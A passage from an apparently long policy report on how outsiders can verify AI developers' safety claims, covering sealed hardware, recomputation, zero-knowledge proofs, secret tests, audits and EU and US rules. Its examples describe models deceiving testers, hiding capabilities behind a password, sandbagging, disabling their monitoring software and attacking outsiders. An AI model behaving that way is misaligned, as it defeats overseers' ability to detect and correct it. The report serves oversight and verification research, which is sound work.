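The product can also change after the test. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a company could save money without changing the product's name: using a smaller model at busy times, doing less precise arithmetic, keeping less of the conversation in memory, reasoning less, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Customers can't detect such changes from the text if they happen only occasionally. Checking the model's weights wouldn't reveal a change to its system prompt, the instructions the company adds to every conversation. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, notes that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led the xAI chatbot to make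 frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025.

### Why testing the public product is not enough

Baker and colleagues argue that an outsider can't fully replace the developer's report by testing the product directly. Such tests miss models that the public can't use, such as one running a disinformation campaign or doing unsafe research inside a company. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers by their prompts or internet addresses and give them better-behaved answers, although Baker and colleagues think this may be difficult.

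Their remaining reason is that people may need to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour. If a model is easy to misuse, its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or somebody may have removed good ones with further training. A test could give identical results in both cases, but the remedies are different. A good score on an honesty test is also ambiguous, because the developer may have made the model honest in general or only trained it to pass that test.

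Outside testers therefore often want more access than a customer gets. With more access they can answer more questions, but at every level of access they still have to take some claims on trust.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Send prompts like any customer | Which model answers, and whether other users get the same one |
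| Private connection before release | Test early versions, sometimes with safeguards off | Which model answers, and that the developer won't keep the prompts |
| Sealed hardware | Run secret prompts on an identified model | The hardware, and any code the tester could not inspect |
| The weights themselves | Read and alter the model's internal activity, or retrain it | That customers will get these weights |
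| Training code, data and saved versions | Look for leaked tests and hidden triggers | That the records are complete |

### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

A developer can identify a model's weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of the whole weight file, like the checkpoint hashes used to check training runs. Nobody can feasibly construct a different model with the same hash. If the testers write their questions after the developer publishes the hash, the model can't have trained on those questions, though it may have trained on similar ones.

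A fingerprint shows that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. It also doesn't show which file a company's servers are running. For that, Trask and colleagues and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use confidential computing inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Put together, their methods work roughly like this:

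1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the list of hashes.
3. The developer and the tester compare the list with the software they agreed to use. Each also sends a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
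4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted test.
5. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test.
6. After release, the company serves the model from an enclave too. Each reply comes with a signed statement, which customers can compare with the published test result.

Step 6 addresses whether the company still uses the model it tested, but it covers safeguards only if the signed list includes them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publicly lists its approved versions of the model, the software running it and the system prompt, so that customers can check all three.

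The cost of using an enclave has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an enclave on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of the difference came from the slower processors, since the enclave only about doubled the cost. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5% on an Nvidia H100, which has built-in support for enclaves.

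To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to round its weights to four bits each. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam correctly, and the full version 58.9%, though a difference in how much text each could handle contributed to the gap. Under their scheme, a company can test the rounded model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the rounded model was made from the full one. But the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a tester looking for deception would need to test both.

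Signed results don't prevent selective reporting either, because a developer can run 27 signed tests and publish one. Baker and colleagues suggest chips that sign a certificate for every piece of work and prevent their owner from skipping or deleting any. The tester could then ask for all the test runs. This would require more secure chips than those now on sale, and the hardware flaws described earlier also affect every other step. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makes of hardware, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the weights or the test.

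### Recomputing a sample of answers

If the Verifier doesn't trust the developer's chips, it can check which model produced an answer by repeating the calculation on a machine it does trust. The developer logs the model's prompts, its replies and the random numbers used to choose each word. The Verifier picks some replies at random, reruns their prompts with the fingerprinted weights and the same random numbers, and compares the results with the logged replies.

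Generating a reply again is a poor way to check the logged one. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that rounding differs slightly with the software and with how many requests a chip handles at once. These differences can change a word, which changes everything after it. A more robust check is to compute, at each token of the logged reply, what the model would have chosen given the logged text before it, so that one disagreement doesn't cause others.

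Suppose an honest company's log disagrees with the recomputation on 2% of tokens, and the log of a company that substitutes a cheaper model disagrees on 10%. In 1,000 tokens, the Verifier would expect about 20 disagreements from the honest company and 100 from the other, which are easy to tell apart. If the substitute's rate were 2.5%, the Verifier would need nearly 10,000 tokens to keep the rates of false alarms and misses to 5% each. Such small differences matter for misalignment because a little extra training could make a model deceptive in rare situations while hardly changing its ordinary replies, and the Verifier would have to sample one of the rare replies to notice.

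The method is also unavailable to ordinary customers because, as Song points out, it requires the weights, the full hidden conversation and the random numbers. An inspectorate with a secure facility could have all of these. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this kind at the engineering firm Amodo that combines recomputation with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Without the taps, a dishonest company could log replies it never sent.

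### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In this case the statement is that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. The main steps are:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash does.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that each step has exactly one correct result.
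3. It runs the model and expresses the calculation as equations that hold only if every step was correct.
4. A program tests the equations at random points. The points depend on what the developer has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient ones.
5. Anyone can check the resulting proof on an ordinary computer, without the weights.

Testing a few random points is enough because the equations are between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values. If the program chooses from q possible values, a false equation passes with probability at most d/q, and q can be extremely large. Solberg calculates an overall error of 2^−103 for Sable, or about 1 in 10^31.

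The difficulty is that proofs are slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes, and that a system that proves whole replies handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute. Two systems from late 2026 do much better. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. Sable, which Solberg built, proves every token of a reply but doesn't yet hide the weights.

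| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, rounded | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Schnabl and colleagues |
| Enclave on an H100, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computation | Trask and colleagues |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 41–50 times the work of running the model | Solberg |
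| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion active per token | 71–93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the text | Song |

At Sable's price, proving all 1,000 answers in the invented deception test would cost about $64 if each took 4,096 tokens. Proving ten million conversations would cost $640,000 every day. Proofs are already affordable for tests and spot checks on a model of that size, but not for everything a company serves. For closed models, a bigger obstacle is that Sable doesn't keep the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, and a company issuing ten million proofs a day would reach that number in under three minutes.

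FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one token, the model's most likely next one after a stretch of text. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks how the company used random numbers to choose words or whether it cut a reply short, and a missing last sentence could matter a great deal in a deception test.

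Both systems also prove claims about the whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 7–9% of positions. A company that wants to use such proofs should therefore run its safety tests on the whole-number version and serve that same version.

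Song's own system avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation, but this gives a looser guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that cheat to save money, which usually involves changing most of the calculation. Someone hiding a model's bad behaviour might need to change only a few words. The system also doesn't check whether the information a model receives from outside tools is true, so a proof about an AI agent wouldn't show that the testers' simulated network behaved as described.

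Proving a training history this way is much further off. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the time to prove one step of light retraining at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a 90-day training run would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for models up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of separate operations, not by proving a full run. For now, re-running random segments of training is more practical.

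### Tests that neither side can copy

Developers want to keep their weights private, and testers their questions. The testers have good reason, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

An enclave can keep both secrets, but each side's software may contain secrets too. If the tester can't read the developer's code, that code might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data outside. Before the code runs, both sides approve it and agree who receives the result.

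A 2026 test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used this approach. MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, supplied questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. This was a considerable step forward from the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

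The pilot still depended heavily on trust in Google. Part of the code for running the model was too difficult to rewrite with approved operations, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. That may be acceptable between partners, but a rival government would probably want the test run in a data centre owned by someone else.

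*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure outside testing as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. A data centre that both sides trust could replace the enclave, but the tester would then need another way to confirm that the developer had brought the right model. The pilot ran on one chip, whereas Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need many connected enclaves. In their tests so far, legal agreements and code review took more effort than computation.

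A model has to read the test questions to answer them, even when they are hidden from its developer. Blinding the developer therefore doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, in which the model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Who checks the test?

Secret tests also create a risk for the developer. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector secretly testing whether a military's AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The inspector's government could use the result to hide its own vehicles. The developer therefore needs a way to check the test, but it could cheat if it saw the questions. A second secret program could check the test, but then somebody would have to check that program.

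Harack and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They offer five partial answers:

- Neutral countries or institutions could see more of the secret material than either side would show the other.
- Experts could publish programs that check tests. A cheat could study them, but would have to work harder.
- Several parties could write private checking programs and compare the results, investigating any disagreement.
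- Each side could declare what a test is for. Somebody could then swap parts of it at random for public equivalents and see whether it still behaves as declared.
- The test's author could commit to the test with a hash before seeing the program that will check it.

Under the last scheme, an author with something to hide must either risk discovery or refuse an obviously harmless check, which would look suspicious. But each checking program works only once, because the next author can prepare for it. Limiting the enclave's output also helps, since a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" can't reveal much at a time. Enough of these results could still reveal something useful when combined.

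The machines that run a test need checking as much as its questions do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which neither side has to trust any digital component. Separate machines repeat the same calculation, and both sides compare the results and watch the equipment. A fault planted in one machine would make the results differ, unless all the machines shared it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a testbed of H100 servers that the start-up Lucid Computing runs to find such weaknesses. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the mechanisms there, and publishes the failures.

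### Reporting on how well models follow the rules

Most readers of a safety report will never take part in an enclave test. Chan, a researcher at GovAI, proposes that developers report how well their models follow their model specs, the documents describing how they intend the models to behave, and what they do to make the models follow them. Companies could start doing this without new hardware. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a model spec.

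For every behaviour in the spec, the developer would publish a test result or explain why it has none. OpenAI's spec, for example, divides honesty into parts such as not lying and expressing uncertainty, and each part would have its own result. Developers would also report how the model behaves after release and describe serious violations. This reporting would expose gaps in testing. Chan notes that the report on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex discusses destructive actions on data but includes no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Mythos 5 lacked a similar disposition in UK AISI's exercise.

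The other half of the proposal concerns conduct. A company would say who is responsible for making the model follow the spec, how it protects the system prompt from unauthorised changes, what would make it withdraw a model, and whether employees can report serious violations. Chan also suggests using attestation to show that the published system prompt is the one in use. If the procedures a company carried out differed from those it announced, and it had no good explanation, that would itself be informative.

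These reports would rely largely on the developer's word, as Chan acknowledges. The scores could also be hard to interpret, because a model that follows a rule in 95% of unusually difficult tests may be more reliable than one that scores 98% on ordinary requests. Companies might respond to the pressure by making their rules vaguer or leaving out the hardest ones. No company would publish a rule telling its model to be secretly loyal to the company, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out secret loyalty. The proposal seems most useful for showing what a company has not tested, which doesn't require trusting any of its scores.

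### What a complete chain would prove

If every link held for the invented deception test, an outsider would know that this model, with these settings, gave four deceptive answers in 1,000, that the developer hadn't trained it on the questions or hidden worse results, and that customers now use the same model. The outsider still wouldn't know whether the model will rarely deceive people in real use, which is the fifth claim under the invented rule.

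The value of the chain depends on the test at the end of it. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit finds such an aim with probability d. Suppose that when the aim exists, the developer passes off a clean result from another model with probability f. The chance of catching the aim is then d(1 − f) instead of d. If d is 58% and f is one half, a clean result lowers the 10% only to 7.3%. A complete chain makes f zero, so a clean result lowers it to 4.5%. But if the model conceals its aim so well that d is only 10%, a complete chain makes almost no difference, lowering the probability after a clean result from 9.5% to 9.1%.

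The chain also doesn't protect against a developer that hides bad behaviour behind a rare input. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows dangerous abilities only when someone enters a password. The developer could submit that model, with the correct fingerprint, and expect it to pass. Harack and colleagues treat the result of any capability test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release.

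An inspector looking for a hidden trigger would need the training code and data. Harack and colleagues suggest searching them for signs of a password, or using the same code to train small models on known data and estimate how capable the large model should be. If the large model performs far below the estimate, it may have hidden capabilities. They are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch a careful attempt at concealment. An aim that arose by accident could be even harder to find in the records, because nobody would have written code to produce it.

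## If a developer keeps today's rules, what does that show about its model?

By late 2026, the companies that build the most capable models had several sets of safety rules to follow, some of them laws and some promises. The rules mostly govern procedure, requiring a company to write a safety plan, carry out assessments, report the results and tell the authorities about serious accidents. Most also cover loss of control or misalignment in some form. But none sets a result that a model must reach on a test of its disposition, as the invented rule does with its 1% limit on deceptive answers.

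A hypothetical example makes the rules easier to compare. A month before release, a company tests whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it when doing so would make a task easier. The model does so in 3 of 200 trials, or 1.5%.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into detailed commitments on safety and security.

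Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

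Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to:

1. identify the systemic risks, which always include loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
2. analyse each risk, using model evaluations that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
3. decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that the company itself has written and justified, with a safety margin
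4. go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards or restrict the model and repeat the assessment

The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the invented case, the report would have to include the 1.5% result, a description of how the company ran the test and at least five random samples of what the model did. It would also have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. A company whose criteria allow a rate of 2% could release the model and still comply with the Code, unless the AI Office rejected its reasoning.

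The Code therefore combines the two kinds of verification. The company measures properties of its model, and the AI Office checks the company's conduct and argument. But for loss of control, the criteria must include risk tiers based on what the model can do, while tiers based on what it tends to do are optional. The duty to run evaluations covers "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so a company could test only some of these. It could then argue that its model can't escape human control and present no evidence that it wouldn't try. Like Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, this argument works only while models are weak, and the Code doesn't specify what evidence about disposition should replace it.

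Samwald and colleagues clearly had dispositions in mind, because their list of possible sources of risk includes misalignment with human intent, power-seeking, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI models. They also want developers to show that test results fairly indicate how a model behaves outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

One exemption could let a change in a model's disposition go unnoticed. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences, including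 in its propensities, that could materially increase the risk. A new disposition that the company hasn't discovered would therefore not disqualify it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model.

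The law's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The framework must also address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The company regularly sends the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, which gives California some information about internal deployment. Casper and Mindermann noted that such deployment was happening without external oversight.

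However, SB 53 lets each company decide what its safety standard requires. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish its framework, breaks it or misleads the public about it. If the framework in the invented case required a committee to review any attempt to disable monitoring, and the committee reviewed the three trials and approved the release, the company would have followed its framework and satisfied the law, even if the review was careless.

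The company wouldn't have to report the three trials as a critical safety incident either. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but excludes cases where an evaluation was designed to elicit this behaviour. This exclusion is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such tests. But the definition is narrow, and the Mythos 5 run in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's project also appears to fall outside it, because nobody was hurt and the model wasn't deceiving its developer.

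New York's legislature came closer to a rule about results in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

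The removed clause contained no test or score, so courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. But it would have let them consider whether a model was too dangerous to deploy. Under the amended act, as in California, the main question is whether the company published its framework, followed it and reported honestly.

### American reviews and the White House Accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June, an executive order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order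 after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Fortune (2026) describes the order as a voluntary collaboration with the companies.

These reviews verify properties, because evaluators examine the model itself. They concentrate on capabilities and security, and a developer meets its obligations under the arrangement by handing over its model, whatever the evaluators find. In the invented case, government evaluators might discover that the model tends to disable its monitor, but only if they tested it with a monitor it could disable. Thirty days is also a short time to investigate a model's disposition, as Apollo's decision not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 suggests.

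The broadest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
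- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The first layer includes alignment, which is more than the voluntary reviews offer. The companies also pledged to ensure that their models don't hack technical systems or access them in unintended ways. Of the current American commitments, this pledge comes closest to a demand about a model's behaviour, and Mythos 5's conduct in July would have breached it. But the Accord sets no test or tolerated rate, and it creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

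The dates came later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also a little odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against.

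In the invented case, the Accord would commit the company to fixing the problem, but the company would decide what counts as a fix. It could retrain the model until the model stopped disabling its monitor, or move the monitor to a computer that the model can't reach. Moving the monitor may well be safer, but it wouldn't change the model's disposition to disable it.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of check | On loss of control or misalignment |
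|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Both | Developer assesses the risk against its own criteria |
| SB 53, California | In force | Conduct | Developer publishes its approach and follows it |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Conduct | Similar to California |
| US pre-release reviews | Voluntary | Property, mainly capability | No stated requirement |
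| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December | Mostly conduct | Developer monitors alignment, with no required result |

There is a reasonable case for not requiring a particular score. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective ways to understand and ensure the safety of these models "remains an evolving challenge". A pass mark written into law in 2025 would have relied on tests that newer models are better at recognising as tests, and would have given companies an incentive to train for them. A procedural rule lets a developer adopt a better test as soon as one exists.

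### What an outside auditor could conclude

The Accord's third layer depends heavily on how much the auditors get to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for this. They want independent auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to state how much confidence each audit justifies. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

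| Level | Access and time | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Testing through an ordinary software connection and some internal documents, for weeks | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Extensive documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals, for months | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
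| 3, high | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring, for years | No undeclared training run exceeded the agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | The company kept to limits on further training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

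In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. With large investments, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they may be more optimistic about auditing than outsiders.

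Much of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is about avoiding what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might study the well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window might still cause harm once the company connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. The public product might be secure while the servers holding the weights are easy to break into. The proposal therefore makes the whole company the main unit of the audit, including its models, its chips and how it makes decisions.

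Each higher level mostly gives the auditor more protection against being misled by the company. At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, the auditor could repeat the 200 trials in the invented case, confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested, and probably notice if the company had picked out favourable results. At level 4, the auditor should be able to catch a company that is actively cheating, which is why Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade". The example conclusions shift accordingly, from the model's capabilities at level 1 to what the company did at levels 3 and 4.

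A company can be honest and still have a misaligned model. Auditors would look for misalignment too, since Brundage and colleagues count systems that pursue the wrong goal among the risks in scope. Level 2 includes checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and level 3 includes extensive interpretability research. But auditors would have the same imperfect methods as everyone else. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques" among the remaining uncertainties. Tamper-evident records at level 4 would make the evidence harder to fake, but they wouldn't help auditors find evidence that current methods miss.

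Mascellino's account of the Accord mentions no level of assurance or minimum access for the auditors. An "independent external audit" could therefore mean three weeks of testing or months of interviews and repeated experiments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit overseer that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies. At level 3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

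### From a kept rule to an aligned model

If a level 4 auditor confirms that a company has kept every rule, what that shows about the model depends on whether the rules were the right ones. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from verification. They recommend that technical experts, policymakers and the people affected work out the rules together. Where rules can't target the danger precisely, they think cautious thresholds may be needed, with regular reviews as understanding improves.

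The thresholds in the EU and California show both the appeal of compute and its limits. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That puts it above the EU's threshold and below California's. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. On average, more compute also produces a more capable model, so the figure is a reasonable first guide to which models deserve attention, although better algorithms are making it a worse one.

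Compute is a much weaker indicator of disposition. Suppose the developer trains the same model a little further, on 10 million tokens of example conversations. This takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or one two-millionth of the original total. Developers use this general kind of training to shape a model's habits, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it to plant hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Depending on the conversations chosen, the training might make the model more honest or more deceptive, but the compute figure would be the same to six significant digits.

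In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Mythos 5.1 did. A threshold designed to catch frontier models would presumably catch both without revealing this difference.

Rules about training data have a similar weakness. The EU Code gives data filtering as an example of a safety measure, partly because some data may produce undesirable propensities. But Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model. An inspector who confirms that a company screened its data therefore learns something about how careful the company was, but little about whether its model is aligned.

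How much compliance should reassure anyone depends on whether a developer with a misaligned model would find the rule harder to keep. Suppose that 10% of new models are seriously misaligned, that 99% of developers with a well-aligned model keep a rule about publishing safety plans, and that 97% of developers with a misaligned model do too. The two figures are close because a developer that doesn't know its model is misaligned has no reason to behave differently. Given that a developer has kept the rule, the chance that its model is misaligned is

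0.10 × 0.97 / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.8%

which is hardly lower than the original 10%. A rule that blocked the release of any model that failed a good audit would do more. With an audit as effective as the best tool in *AuditBench*, the earlier calculation gave about 4.5%. Most of that reassurance would come from the quality of the audit, and a rule that requires an audit without specifying its quality could fall anywhere between the two figures.

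A broken rule can be more informative than a kept one. If a company skips an assessment it promised, or refuses an auditor access without good reason, outsiders have grounds to doubt its other claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals, as financial auditors do. Such breaches are a reason to give less weight to the company's assurances about its model, but they don't show that the model is misaligned.

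When Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during an exercise in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months and Anthropic had signed the EU Code. Whether or not Anthropic had followed both in every detail, its audits before release had missed the problem. A regulator could therefore have correctly confirmed that Anthropic carried out those audits without learning how the model would behave in the exercise.

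### Why procedures still matter

Someone who favours procedural rules could reply that the rules aren't meant to prove that a model is aligned. They determine whether anyone looks for warning signs, whether the people who find them can report them, and whether somebody with authority has to respond. In system safety engineering, which treats accidents as failures of a whole organisation as well as of its equipment, these safeguards are a large part of what safety means.

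The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is the standard example of a decision process that failed despite evidence of danger. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

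The quality of a company's tests limits what such a process can add. Let d be the chance that the tests reveal a dangerous tendency if the model has one, and r the chance that the company then responds effectively. The chance that the tendency is both found and dealt with is d × r. If d is 58% and r is 50%, this is 29%. Raising r to 90% through better management would increase it to 52%, while raising d to 90% with a better test would increase it to only 45%. But the result can't exceed d, however good the process is. If the model conceals its tendency so well that d is 10%, even a perfectly run company will deal with it at most one time in ten.

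Several of today's rules aim at r. Under the EU Code, signatories must allocate responsibility for each part of their risk management and promote a healthy risk culture. They must also review their framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are no longer acceptable. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The Accord's board committee is supposed to make sure somebody fixes the problems auditors identify. In the invented case, these measures make it harder for a product manager with a deadline to dismiss three trials out of 200 as a glitch.

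Evidence about procedures also helps outsiders judge other evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to know who wrote a document and what incentives the writer had before deciding how much to trust it. Similarly, if a safety case states that staff investigate every alert from the monitoring system, an auditor has to check whether they do, because the technical argument fails if the alerts go unread.

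Procedures can also become a formality. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that they had missed the dangers it was meant to find. The aircraft would still have passed a check that the required document existed.

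An AI company could make the same mistake with a safety framework, particularly if its earlier models caused no serious trouble. A level 2 auditor might notice, since audits at that level include comparing written policy with what staff in different departments say happens. The auditor could ask who read the report on the three trials, what they did about it, and whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of such a finding.

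## Which kind of check does more to reduce the risk from misaligned AI?

A property check can show that a model is dangerous, and a conduct check can show whether the developer withheld it. Neither reduces the risk until somebody acts on the result. People who worry about misalignment mostly agree on that, but they disagree about what to rely on while tests of a model's disposition are as weak as they were in late 2026. Some would halt development and verify the halt. Others would require developers to show each system is safe before building or releasing it, or would slow development while the tests improve.

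### Halting development and verifying the halt

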